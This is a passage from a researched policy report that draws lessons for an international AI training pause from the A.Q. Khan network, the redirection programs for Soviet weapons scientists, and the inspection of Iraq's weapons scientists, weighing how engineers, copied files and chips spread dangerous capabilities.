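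Fear, Egypt's shortage of money and the technical failures all contributed, so nobody can say how many engineers the job offers alone would have brought back. The offers were cheaper than the alternatives and dealt with the reason many of the engineers had left. The MIRI team similarly proposes that, during a pause, the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

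By the mid-1960s, West Germany was building the third stage of a European satellite launcher, so it could offer rocket engineers work on rockets. States party to the pause would lack this advantage because they could not offer pretraining researchers frontier training.

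## What did the A.Q. Khan network show about what one engineer can carry?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the best-known example of one engineer spreading a dangerous technology. He took documents from his Dutch employer, helped Pakistan get nuclear weapons, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, although some of his customers received very little of value for what they paid. The German engineers in Egypt, by contrast, sold their labor to a foreign government, and most then went home.

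### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Urenco made fuel for power stations, but centrifuges can also produce material for bombs. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, reports that within a week Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate more advanced German designs and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days.

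By then Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan. He wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test. He later said that Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 had also driven him. According to *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012), he also complained in the letter that a Pakistani steel mill had failed to offer him a job seven years earlier.

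Dutch intelligence had watched Khan almost from the start because he asked about things outside his own work. In October 1975, after he had spent three years around the designs, his employer, FDO, moved him away from enrichment. Two months later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. A training pause would move thousands of engineers off sensitive work at once, but it would likewise come too late to stop anyone who had already copied the files.

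An article from the Acronym Institute suggests that Khan's list of suppliers may have mattered more than his blueprints. He also knew what a working plant looked like. Pakistan supplied nearly everything else. Its embassy in Belgium had started buying parts from Urenco's suppliers before he came home. In 1976, after Khan quarreled with the country's Atomic Energy Commission, Bhutto gave him his own laboratory. The state paid for its staff, its plant at Kahuta and years of purchases through front companies.

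*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes a television interview in which Khan said his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978 and reached weapons grade in early 1983. He said he told Pakistan's president in December 1984, nine years after his return, that a weapon was ready. Khan tended to claim too much credit, since the rival Atomic Energy Commission developed Pakistan's first generation of weapons.

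### What the customers got

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the change because they assumed everything he bought was for Pakistan. By then he headed a state laboratory and had surplus machines to sell, so his exports are weaker evidence of what an ordinary employee could carry away.

| Program | What Khan or his network supplied | Time | Result |
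|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs, supplier contacts, Khan himself | 7 years from his return | Weapons-grade uranium |
| Iran | Drawings, parts, some complete machines | 19 years from the 1987 deal | A small group of machines running steadily |
| North Korea | Sample machines, drawings, advice | About 15 years from the mid-1990s deal | About 2,000 machines |
| Libya | Parts, a workshop, weapon designs | 12 years from the 1991 deal | No enriched uranium |

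Iran's slowness had several causes. By Iran's own account, as summarized by Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA), only three researchers worked on the project until 1993, and they did not ask the network for help with technical problems. Iran then had trouble manufacturing parts until 1999. An Iranian official quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Natanz scales up* said 10 to 20 machines first ran stably with uranium in April 2006. Iran had also suspended enrichment for much of the preceding two years during negotiations with European governments. Three researchers would have struggled with almost any design, so missing know-how can't explain the whole delay.

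North Korea did much better, although its first purchase, in the 1980s, was reportedly useless. In the 1990s Khan's laboratory obtained North Korean missiles and sent centrifuges in part payment. Heinonen (2020) calls what North Korea received "a starter kit" and stresses that development and large-scale manufacture still took years. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited the resulting plant in November 2010 and was stunned by its size and sophistication (Hecker, 2010). North Korea may also have had more teaching than the others. Khan went there at least 13 times, and the Washington Institute reports his claim that Pakistan had given technical advice for at least six years.

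### Libya

Before Libya tried to buy a centrifuge plant, it hired a foreign specialist, who worked with Libyan technicians on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* says he had reportedly worked for a German firm. After about a decade, they had not produced a working centrifuge, though the Libyans had learned some things that were useful later.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, reconstructed Libya's dealings with Khan in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior official turned him down because the work would demand too much of Libyan science and industry. Libya did buy information around 1991, though its officials thought it wasn't worth the price. In 1997 Libya received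 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in 2000 it successfully tested a single centrifuge.

Libya then ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type, with about a million parts in total. Crates began arriving in large numbers in December 2002, but they contained no rotating parts, so nobody could have assembled a complete machine. The network also sold Libya weapon designs, including notes from lectures by Chinese experts. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

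An analysis in War on the Rocks blames the way Muammar Gaddafi governed. Rulers like him weaken state institutions to protect themselves, which leaves them without organizations that can plan and review a complicated project. They may even believe a failing project is going well.

Libya might still have succeeded eventually. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* estimates that it could have assembled its plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, which had promised continuing technical help. That seems optimistic, because a South African company had already tried and failed to make the most sensitive parts, and an attempt to manufacture components in Dubai had stalled for lack of skilled labor. But United Nations sanctions had also delayed Libya's purchases during the 1990s, so its weak institutions don't explain the whole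 twelve years.

### Traders, engineers and courts

Khan's chief organizer was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had started in his uncle's trading firm. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had worked for a company that sold vacuum equipment to several secret nuclear programs. He shared in the few million dollars from the first sale to Iran. The Swiss engineer Urs Tinner allegedly supervised production at a Malaysian factory called SCOPE, whose representatives said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In South Africa, Johan Meyer's company built equipment for Libya, and he admitted knowing it was for an enrichment plant.

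Most people in the network apparently worked for money. Khan also earned a lot, reportedly more than $100 million from Libya alone, but Albright and Hinderstein say he was also motivated by sympathy for other Muslim countries and hostility to Western controls. Pollack thinks he mainly craved admiration, and points to the schools, public buildings and gold medals that bore his name. His superiors' role is still unclear, and Khan blamed himself, the generals and foreigners at various times. A book reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that he acted partly for the state and partly as an independent businessman.

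American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003, Iran told inspectors that its contaminated equipment had come from Pakistan, and authorities seized Libya-bound centrifuge parts from a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Libya gave up its program that December and named its suppliers. Khan confessed on television on February 4, 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, though he remained under house arrest for years.

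The courts did little more. A Dutch court had sentenced Khan in absentia to four years for espionage in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors could not reach him in Pakistan or recover the documents, so they dropped the case. A year after his confession, Pakistan had detained many of his associates but prosecuted none. Elsewhere, prosecutors often lacked evidence that investigators in other countries already had. A German court eventually sentenced Lerch to five and a half years. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who had worked with Meyer, got a suspended sentence in South Africa, and a Swiss court that convicted Tinner, his father and his brother in 2012 sent none of them back to prison. These sentences would do little to deter an AI engineer weighing a large illegal offer.

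### Did the network make proliferation easier?

When news of the A.Q. Khan network broke, many experts thought such networks would make nuclear weapons easier to get. Braun and Chyba (2004) argued in *Proliferation Rings* that developing countries were starting to trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, which would cut the time and cost of getting weapons. They argued that export controls would become pointless if these countries no longer needed suppliers in industrialized ones. Albright and Hinderstein thought Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. But the network depended on European engineers and machine tools to the end, and its workshops had the most trouble with the components that were hardest to make.

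Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, takes nearly the opposite view. His 2005 article *Ringing In Proliferation* argued that Iran, Libya and North Korea lacked the tacit knowledge that blueprints leave out, and so had not significantly shortened their programs. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he goes further and contends that the network slowed proliferation overall.

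Montgomery's argument starts with the plans Khan stole, which were incomplete and inaccurate, described a machine Urenco had already abandoned, and did not explain why its designers had made their choices. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design for Khan's and had to change its other enrichment plans to match. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while programs that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya then inherited the same difficult design. Because all the buyers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They tracked the BBC China's cargo from the factory, and the network's collapse exposed its customers as well as its members.

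The comparison of six years with two is weaker than it sounds, because the programs used different machines in different countries. Montgomery observes that states that seek help are often the least able to use it. Such states would probably have been slow anyway, so their slowness doesn't prove that the help held them back. North Korea is the hardest case for his argument. He replies that its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium and did not rely on Khan's help, but he accepts that the centrifuges have since added to its stockpile. His point about detection is stronger, since it doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened without the network.

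The six-year estimate comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who doubts that technology is much of a barrier. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that he had studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. He said that running a research program remains difficult, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed at it. He therefore thinks governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

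If Kemp is right, stopping Khan at the Dutch border would have gained less time than people assume, though it might still have gained some years. A declassified American study, described by the National Security Archive, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. The different results of Khan's customers also support Kemp's emphasis on management. North Korea and Libya both bought from Khan, but North Korea ended up with a large plant, while Libya had a few test machines and a warehouse of parts.

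### Files, chips and people

Khan's blueprints described machines that somebody still had to build, but an engineer who left with a copied AI model would bring her new employer a finished product, provided the employer had the chips to run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Copied training code could mislead a buyer in the way Montgomery describes. It contains choices that suited one company's cluster, often without the reasons for them. A state with 5,000 older accelerators might waste months on a method designed for 100,000 new ones when a simpler method would work better. An engineer who came with the code could prevent that mistake, which is one reason to worry more about theft and defection together than either alone.

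Files are also much harder to recover than hardware. Inspectors could account for most of the centrifuge parts, but the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, was electronic, so nobody can show that every copy is gone.

On hardware, the comparison favors a pause. Khan's supplier list was valuable because many ordinary engineering firms could make centrifuge parts, whereas only a few companies can make leading AI accelerators. Smugglers could still use the network's methods, such as front companies in Dubai and false statements about the final customer. They would have an advantage over Tahir, because accelerators arrive finished, while Libya's million centrifuge parts still had to be assembled. But a frontier cluster needs tens of thousands of accelerators, and diverting that many would be difficult to hide from the manufacturer.

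Neither Libya's hired expert nor Iran's three researchers made much progress, while Khan had the support of a whole laboratory. If David Luan's estimate is about right, a lone defector would supply roughly 1% of the people needed to lead a frontier project. She might spend ten years explaining what she needed in a country like Gaddafi's Libya, and would be most dangerous in a competent laboratory that was missing a few answers.

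AI agents could change this more than anything else. Libya could buy machines but not trained staff, whereas a state with a stolen model and enough chips would get some of both. But the agents of late 2026 still needed experts to direct them, and Kemp says directing research was the part Libya could not manage.

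## Did paying former Soviet weapons scientists keep their skills from spreading?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq and North Korea could soon hire its weapons scientists. They set up redirection programs, which pay former weapons experts to do peaceful work so that they don't sell their skills. Few of the scientists ever turned up in those countries, but the payments are only one of several possible reasons.

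### What governments feared in 1992

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes for developing and making weapons of mass destruction. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites an estimate that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked at these institutes when the country collapsed. Even the low figure is six times the number of technical staff at the top AI companies.

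State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at the Livermore laboratory (summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*). The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reported that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month and was often paid months late.

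North Korea was already recruiting in April 1991, when North Koreans at a conference in Beijing invited Anatoly Rubtsov, who had worked on Soviet missiles, to set up a research institute in North Korea and staff it with Russian engineers (Shuster, 2018, *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal*). The recruits included staff of the Makeyev design bureau, which made submarine-launched missiles. The North Koreans chose people from the whole production line, from fuel specialists to nose cone designers (*Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, IOL, reprinted from The Washington Post). They offered $1,200 a month, 200 times what some of the engineers earned at home.

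Ten people left for North Korea in August 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*. On October 15, Russian authorities stopped about 60 more at a Moscow airport. The Post dates this to 1993 and counts family members in the group. The Russian missile designer Yuri Solomonov admitted in 2017 that some engineers reached North Korea anyway. They had broken no Russian law, and Georgy Kunadze, then a deputy foreign minister, told Shuster that the government could only try to reason with them.

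In June 2016, North Korea successfully tested a missile that appears to share its engine and many design features with an old Makeyev missile, the R-27. The link is partly circumstantial, but analysts think North Korea had Russian designs many years before it had the materials and machine tools to use them. A non-party state with a large cluster could use an AI engineer's knowledge much sooner.

Other cases are less clear. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Danilenko, who spent three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute and later faced accusations of helping Iran. He denied this and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. According to the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Iranian officials also visited institutes that had worked on biological weapons, and two people there told journalists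 they knew a "half-dozen" colleagues who had traveled to Iran.

### How the science centers worked

In 1991, Germany proposed paying the scientists. The United States, Germany and Russia announced plans for an International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow in February 1992, but the founders didn't sign the agreement until November, after Rubtsov's recruits had reached the airport. Some members of the Russian parliament feared that the center's staff would use their diplomatic status to spy, and President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament before it ratified the agreement. The ISTC opened in March 1994, too late to help during the first two years of the crisis. A training pause would idle engineers within days, so a redirection program for them would have to be ready when the pause began.

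A similar center opened in Ukraine. By March 2001 donors had committed $328.5 million to projects at the two centers, including about $159 million from the United States, $105 million from the European Union and $37 million from Japan. Each donor chose which projects to pay for. The American government reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year, checking whether they conflicted with its foreign policy, whether the science was good and whether the work could help build weapons. It rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, for example, because the same technology could launch several warheads. At least half of each team had to be senior weapons scientists.

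The scientists' government had to approve every proposal and certify the applicants' weapons experience, which American officials could not verify independently. Four biological institutes under Russia's defense ministry never submitted proposals, so the program could not reach their scientists.

The centers paid senior scientists directly, at $20 to $22 a day, tax-free. The average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. In 2000, about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects, or 9% to 22% of the estimated total. Three quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less that year, earning at most about $2,000. GAO noted that auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time.

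Spending by the two centers peaked at about $100 million a year around 2003. The ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives a total of more than $1.6 billion and 80,000 scientists, apparently including work since 2015. That is about $20,000 per scientist, including equipment, travel and overheads.

By 2007 Russia was richer, and a senior official of its atomic energy agency told American auditors that the country's scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk. The last Russian projects ended in December 2014, and Russia withdrew from the ISTC in mid-2015. By then, 60,000 people at 600 institutions had taken part. The ISTC moved its head office to Kazakhstan.

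### What the grants changed

Ten years after the ISTC opened, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber complained that they had seen no evidence that such programs worked (PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*). To find out, they had surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The lecture gives the figure as 21%, for a question about moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

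Half of the respondents had received Western grants, and 12% of these would consider going, compared with 25% of the rest. (The simple average is 18.5%, so the overall figure of 21% is presumably weighted.) Ball concluded that "the programs work."

The comparison can't fully support that conclusion. Scientists who won Western grants may have been better researchers with more friends in the West, and so less interested in Iran from the start. Rejected applicants would have made a fairer comparison group, but there were only about 70 of them, and the lecture combines them with scientists who had never applied. Grant recipients also had a reason to give the answer their sponsors wanted, since the State Department's ISTC program had paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out the people who had designed the nuclear weapons.

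A separate program allows a better test of what money does, because a formula decided who qualified. Soon after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500 each, perhaps five months' pay for a mid-level researcher. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists just above the formula's cutoff with those just below it, who should have been much the same apart from the grant. Near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications and made scientists significantly more likely to stay in science.

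Ganguli's study of Soros's grants is the strongest evidence that a small payment at the right moment can keep people in their field. However, Soros was not trying to stop weapons scientists from emigrating, and Ganguli did not measure whether the grants had that effect. In a training pause, such payments might limit proliferation, but they would also slow the loss of know-how.

The US Energy Department ran another program, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired weapons institutes with American companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reconstructed the payments for 97 of the program's projects, which had 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 54% had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. Fifteen percent of participants, probably including some of the same people, were born in 1970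 or later and so were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The proposal for one project listed 27 people, but the project paid 152.

The 54% figure may overstate the waste, because some participants may have preferred not to mention weapons work, and three American laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask about participants' backgrounds. The Energy Department later had its intelligence office check the lists of names, according to GAO.

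Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, who might otherwise have left for the West. Some institutes also used it to stay open. A program meant to reduce the danger from Soviet-era weapons experts was therefore helping their employers train new staff. If a government paid AI laboratories instead of individual engineers during a pause, it could easily end up helping the laboratories do the same.

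### Knowledge that left anyway

Most scientists who emigrated did not go to hostile states, but their moves are still evidence of how knowledge spreads. Ganguli matched the Soviet-era papers of Russian scientists who moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who stayed. After a scientist moved, citations to their earlier papers rose relative to the matched papers. The effect was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics.

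The papers had been public for years, but more people used them once the author had arrived. Some of the increase may only reflect Americans citing people they have met. Still, it suggests that published knowledge spreads better when someone is there to explain it. A non-party state could read most published AI research without hiring anyone, but an idled engineer could tell it which papers mattered.

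Experts can also teach without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that the Soviet brain drain increasingly involved training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet states. In July 1998, Russia closed one such program, for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg, on national security grounds. Liang Mong-song taught Samsung's engineers before he joined the company. An AI engineer could do the same by video call, and inspectors who checked only her address and employer would see nothing unusual.

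### Why so few seem to have gone

Nobody has a reliable count of the scientists who took their skills abroad. A United Nations panel asked Russia for the names of weapons scientists who might have passed through on their way to North Korea and got no answer. A rocket scientist in Ukraine agreed to talk to Shuster about his work in Pyongyang, then changed his mind. A union organizer at Yuzhmash, a Ukrainian missile factory, said that workers had gone to North Korea, Iran and Pakistan over the years. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser who said that about 300 biological weapons scientists had emigrated, but nobody knew how many were in countries of concern. The total may be well above the number of known cases, though an exodus of thousands would have been hard to miss.

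The grants can't explain why there was no exodus in 1992 and 1993, because the science centers had not yet opened. Even after they opened, most senior scientists did no work for them in a given year. The grants may still have mattered to the people who received them, and they provided more than income. Dimitry Bazyka, a Ukrainian nuclear specialist, told Shuster that being able to continue working "gave us a reason to value ourselves."

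Loyalty probably helped too. Ball found that Russian scientists felt strongly responsible for how others used their research and put national interests above their own. Most also supported limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. They may not all have been sincere in interviews, but those who held these views would have been reluctant to work for North Korea.

Age and family ties presumably kept others at home. Older scientists were less willing to go, and most of the unemployed weapons experts in Ukraine were middle-aged or elderly, according to Curtis Bjelajac, director of the Ukrainian center. Family ties explain less when the employer will take the whole family, as North Korea apparently would.

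State controls stopped people from leaving at the airport in October 1992, but only after ten others had left. Kunadze said Russia's borders were open at the time and the country was "a total mess," so controls are unlikely to explain much of the restraint in those years. Controls later became stricter, and by 2018 Ukrainian scientists who sold their expertise abroad could face treason charges.

Weak demand and better alternatives are the most convincing explanations because both existed from the beginning. Few governments wanted these specialists and had the industry to use them. Libya had told Khan in 1984 that a centrifuge project would be too demanding for its scientists. A former head of a biological weapons institute who was desperate for work offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 and to the president of a Russian republic in 1993, but there is no sign that either hired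 him. Scientists also had little reason to choose North Korea if they could work at a Moscow bank or an American university, and thousands did move to the West or leave science for business.

No study has separated these causes, and they may have worked together. A determined employer could have outbid a grant of $2,000 a year, but the grant might have been enough for someone who already preferred to stay. Donors later decided that the danger had passed and cut their support. Yuzhmash then lost its main customer because of the war with Russia, and between 2014 and 2017 its workforce shrank to a sixth of its earlier size. Thousands of missile workers lost their jobs at a time when the redirection program in Ukraine had little money to help them.

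### Would grants work for AI engineers?

The ISTC is a poor precedent for monitoring where former frontier researchers work, though Scher and colleagues cite it as one. The center knew what its scientists were doing only while they worked on its projects, and it relied on their own governments to identify them. Another version of the MIRI draft's *Article IX* would have states monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, which goes much further than the ISTC did.

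The right people would be easier to identify in AI because companies publish lists of contributors to their models and keep employment records. A redirection program would therefore be less likely to pay people with no relevant experience. But a state could still keep its most important engineers out of the program, as Russia's defense ministry did with its biologists.

Scher and colleagues also use the ISTC to argue for incentives alongside penalties, and here the comparison is more helpful. The 5,000 engineers are few enough that a program could include them all. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost about three times as much annually as the ISTC has spent in its entire history, but rich governments could afford that, and they could employ everyone full time.

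A program for AI engineers during a pause would have to do more than the ISTC, whose goal was much more modest. The ISTC wanted to stop weapons scientists from selling their knowledge abroad, and the National Research Council stressed that the center never intended to move every one of them entirely into civilian work. Its grants covered about half of a scientist's time on average, and the program did not count it as a failure if someone spent the other half designing Russian missiles. An AI engineer who split the week between safety research and restricted research would be violating the pause agreement.

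Money would also have less effect on AI engineers. The ISTC paid five times the average wage to people who were struggling to feed their families, while many of Anthropic's engineers are already rich. Matching North Korea's offer of 200 times current salary would cost $200 million a year for an engineer earning $1 million. An ordinary grant is also unlikely to persuade such an engineer to stay.

For a foreign engineer whose American visa depends on her job, the most valuable part of a grant might be permission to stay in the country. The ISTC never had to arrange this because it paid scientists where they already lived.

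The interesting work the ISTC offered may be the most useful part of it to copy. A redirection program could compete with a non-party state's cluster by giving idled engineers monitored accelerators for safety research. But its reviewers would constantly face the satellite rocket problem, because a method that helps researchers understand or control a model may also help them build a stronger one.

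AI engineers are also easier to hire than Soviet weapons scientists were. Many already work outside their country of birth, and they have friends at laboratories around the world. If the Soviet scientists stayed home mainly because demand for their skills was weak, whether non-party states can get accelerators will matter more than the size of the grants.

Finally, the programs for Soviet scientists addressed a problem that would shrink with time. Bjelajac told Shuster that the aim was to keep people busy until they found private work or grew too old to go abroad. An idled AI engineer might be thirty, and decades away from being too old to move. Russia's economy also recovered, which gave its scientists other ways to earn a living, but an economic recovery would not make frontier training legal again. A redirection program might therefore have to continue until the pause ended, or at least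 until the engineers' knowledge was no longer worth paying for.

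## What became of Iraq's weapons scientists under inspection and after the 2003 invasion?

Iraq is the closest historical case to a training pause. Its weapons scientists lost their work because an international ban made it illegal, and inspectors then spent years checking that they had stopped. Soviet weapons scientists, by contrast, lost their incomes because the state ran out of money. Iraq's nuclear scientists had in fact stopped, but the inspectors couldn't establish this by asking them.

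### The 1991 ban

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of a formal cease-fire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every facility for researching, developing or making them, and submit to long-term monitoring, as *On-Site Inspection Measures and Interviews* summarizes. Similar terms covered nuclear weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a new UN commission inspected the rest. The resolution didn't restrict where Iraq's weapons scientists could work.

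The fullest account of what became of Iraq's weapons scientists is the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 Duelfer report. The group was an American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. It found that Iraq's nuclear program had several thousand staff when the program ended in 1991.

Inspectors learned whom to question partly from Iraq's own lists. By early 2003 Iraq had given the IAEA the names and workplaces of 430 key nuclear staff, which the agency thought covered the great majority of the essential people. The list of chemical weapons specialists was much less complete. Iraq named fewer than 132, while the UN inspectors' databases held more than 325, according to an IAEA press statement. Iraq then supplied another 183 names. The inspectors noticed the gap only because they had kept their own files. AI companies' published contributor lists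 would give inspectors a similar check for as long as the companies kept publishing them.

### Jobs in state companies

Iraq at first hid most of its nuclear program. In May 1991 Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, ordered staff to collect incriminating documents and equipment. Researchers had to clear out their laboratories, some of which were set up again in universities. One Baghdad university refused a laboratory because it feared inspectors would find it.

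Iraq dissolved its main nuclear weapons organization in March 1992 and moved its people, often in whole groups, to state companies in the arms industry. One former nuclear scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that the aim was to keep researchers together for a revived program. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran the arms industry from 1997, said that people had simply gone where their skills fitted. The Iraq Survey Group found no clear evidence of the intent the scientist described. Both explanations would produce much the same job assignments, so an inspector couldn't have told which was true from knowing where everybody worked.

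The groups that stayed together mostly consisted of specialists in the same field. By 1997 the program's chemists were at one company, its materials scientists at another and its designers at a third. This probably preserved individual skills better than the ability to run a whole weapons project, which requires all these specialists to work together.

Promotion also took people away from technical work. The Iraq Survey Group lists the later jobs of 20 former nuclear specialists, and by the late 1990s nine of them were directors general, mostly of state companies. The state could still locate these nine, but they presumably did little engineering.

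Iraq used money and force to keep its specialists. Former nuclear staff earned more than their colleagues until Huwaysh ended the pay gap. By 1999 many scientists were leaving Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission because conditions were poor. Saddam then raised salaries and forbade scientists to leave their posts. The regime also kept them from leaving the country. The arms industry's university research projects increased from about 40 in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002, which gave former weapons scientists a way to teach younger ones.

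Some of the new work may have been worthless. Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had led nuclear weapons design before 1991, took charge of a project to build an electric gun for shooting down aircraft, and at least half a dozen former colleagues joined the project. Amir al-Sa'di, Saddam's science adviser, thought the idea ridiculous and suspected that somebody had invented the project to get funding. The Iraq Survey Group judged that the gun could have helped nuclear weapons research after a lot more development, but found no sign that this was its purpose. During a pause, a company could also keep a pretraining team together on a permitted project that made little commercial sense. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether the project was a waste of money or a way to hold the team in reserve.

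### What was left after twelve years

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capabilities once UN sanctions ended. It found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear program before then, and judged that the program's "intellectual capital decayed" in the meantime.

The IAEA had already reached a similar view before the war, when it reported that Iraq's core of centrifuge expertise appeared to have largely broken up. In its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the agency compared Iraq's staff list with what centrifuge experts had told it in interviews. It found that less than a third of the people who had worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1991 were still at the company that succeeded their group.

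This evidence mostly shows where people worked, since neither organization reports testing anyone's skills. Bombing, sanctions and a declining economy had also ruined much of the equipment the scientists would have needed. The case is therefore a poor guide to how fast skills fade from disuse alone. AI engineers in a pause would have working AI chips and legal jobs much closer to their old ones, so their skills would probably fade more slowly.

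Iraq's failure to hold the centrifuge group together applies better to a training pause. The government valued these people highly and could forbid them to resign, yet most left the successor company anyway. A democracy that wanted to keep a frontier AI team in reserve for twelve years would have less power to stop people leaving, though it could pay them far more.

### Interviews with a minder present

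Inspectors needed interviews because Iraq had destroyed many weapons and records in 1991 without supervision. UNMOVIC, the commission that took over the UN's non-nuclear inspections in 1999, acknowledged in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that many of the interviews went badly. Inspectors asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer. Some recordings were unintelligible, and interviewers who compared notes afterward found they had understood the same answers very differently. Inspectors also had to avoid questions that might endanger an interviewee who made a slip.

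Interviews worked better when combined with other evidence. Inspectors exposed Iraq's undeclared work on the nerve agent VX partly through purchasing records, which showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of ingredients. Interviews with scientists then helped the inspectors find gaps in Iraq's account, and chemical samples confirmed that VX had been present.

Government minders usually sat in on interviews, and scientists had good reason to fear them. Kamil defected to Jordan in 1995 and talked to inspectors. He returned to Iraq the next year, and members of his clan killed him within days.

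In November 2002 the Security Council's Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to question people in private, at a place of the inspectors' choosing. They could also take interviewees and their families abroad. UNMOVIC began asking for private interviews, with these results:

| Date in 2003 | People asked | Private interviews held | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 16 | 0 | IAEA |
| March 7 | 38 | 10 | Al-Bab |
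| March 18, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Today |

The March 7 figures come from a speech by Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, which Al-Bab reproduces. The final figures come from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. At first the scientists insisted on having a witness. Later many asked to tape the conversation, perhaps so they could prove that they had said nothing disloyal. Of the 17 people the IAEA selected and interviewed, only two agreed to talk in private and without a tape.

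The inspectors never used their right to interview scientists abroad. The IAEA had settled the locations, the asylum guarantees and the list of interviewees, and Blix had said in a speech that he would request such interviews "shortly," but the inspectors had to leave eleven days later. Agres's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* reports that on March 20, a day after the American attack began, the US Senate voted to admit up to 500 Iraqi scientists and their families in return for information. The offer would have been more useful to the inspectors a few months earlier.

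The IAEA found most of its interviews inside Iraq significantly helpful in understanding what Iraq could still do. It had found no sign of a revived nuclear program and expected to be able to give credible assurance that there was none after two or three more months of work. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) was less satisfied. His inspectors had questioned only a handful of the many people who Iraq said had destroyed its biological and chemical weapons, and he warned that the regime "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews."

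### Mahdi Obeidi

Mahdi Obeidi led Iraq's centrifuge program before 1991 and later became a director general in the arms industry. In mid-2003 he gave the occupying forces a complete set of workable centrifuge blueprints and some components, which he had hidden at his home for twelve years.

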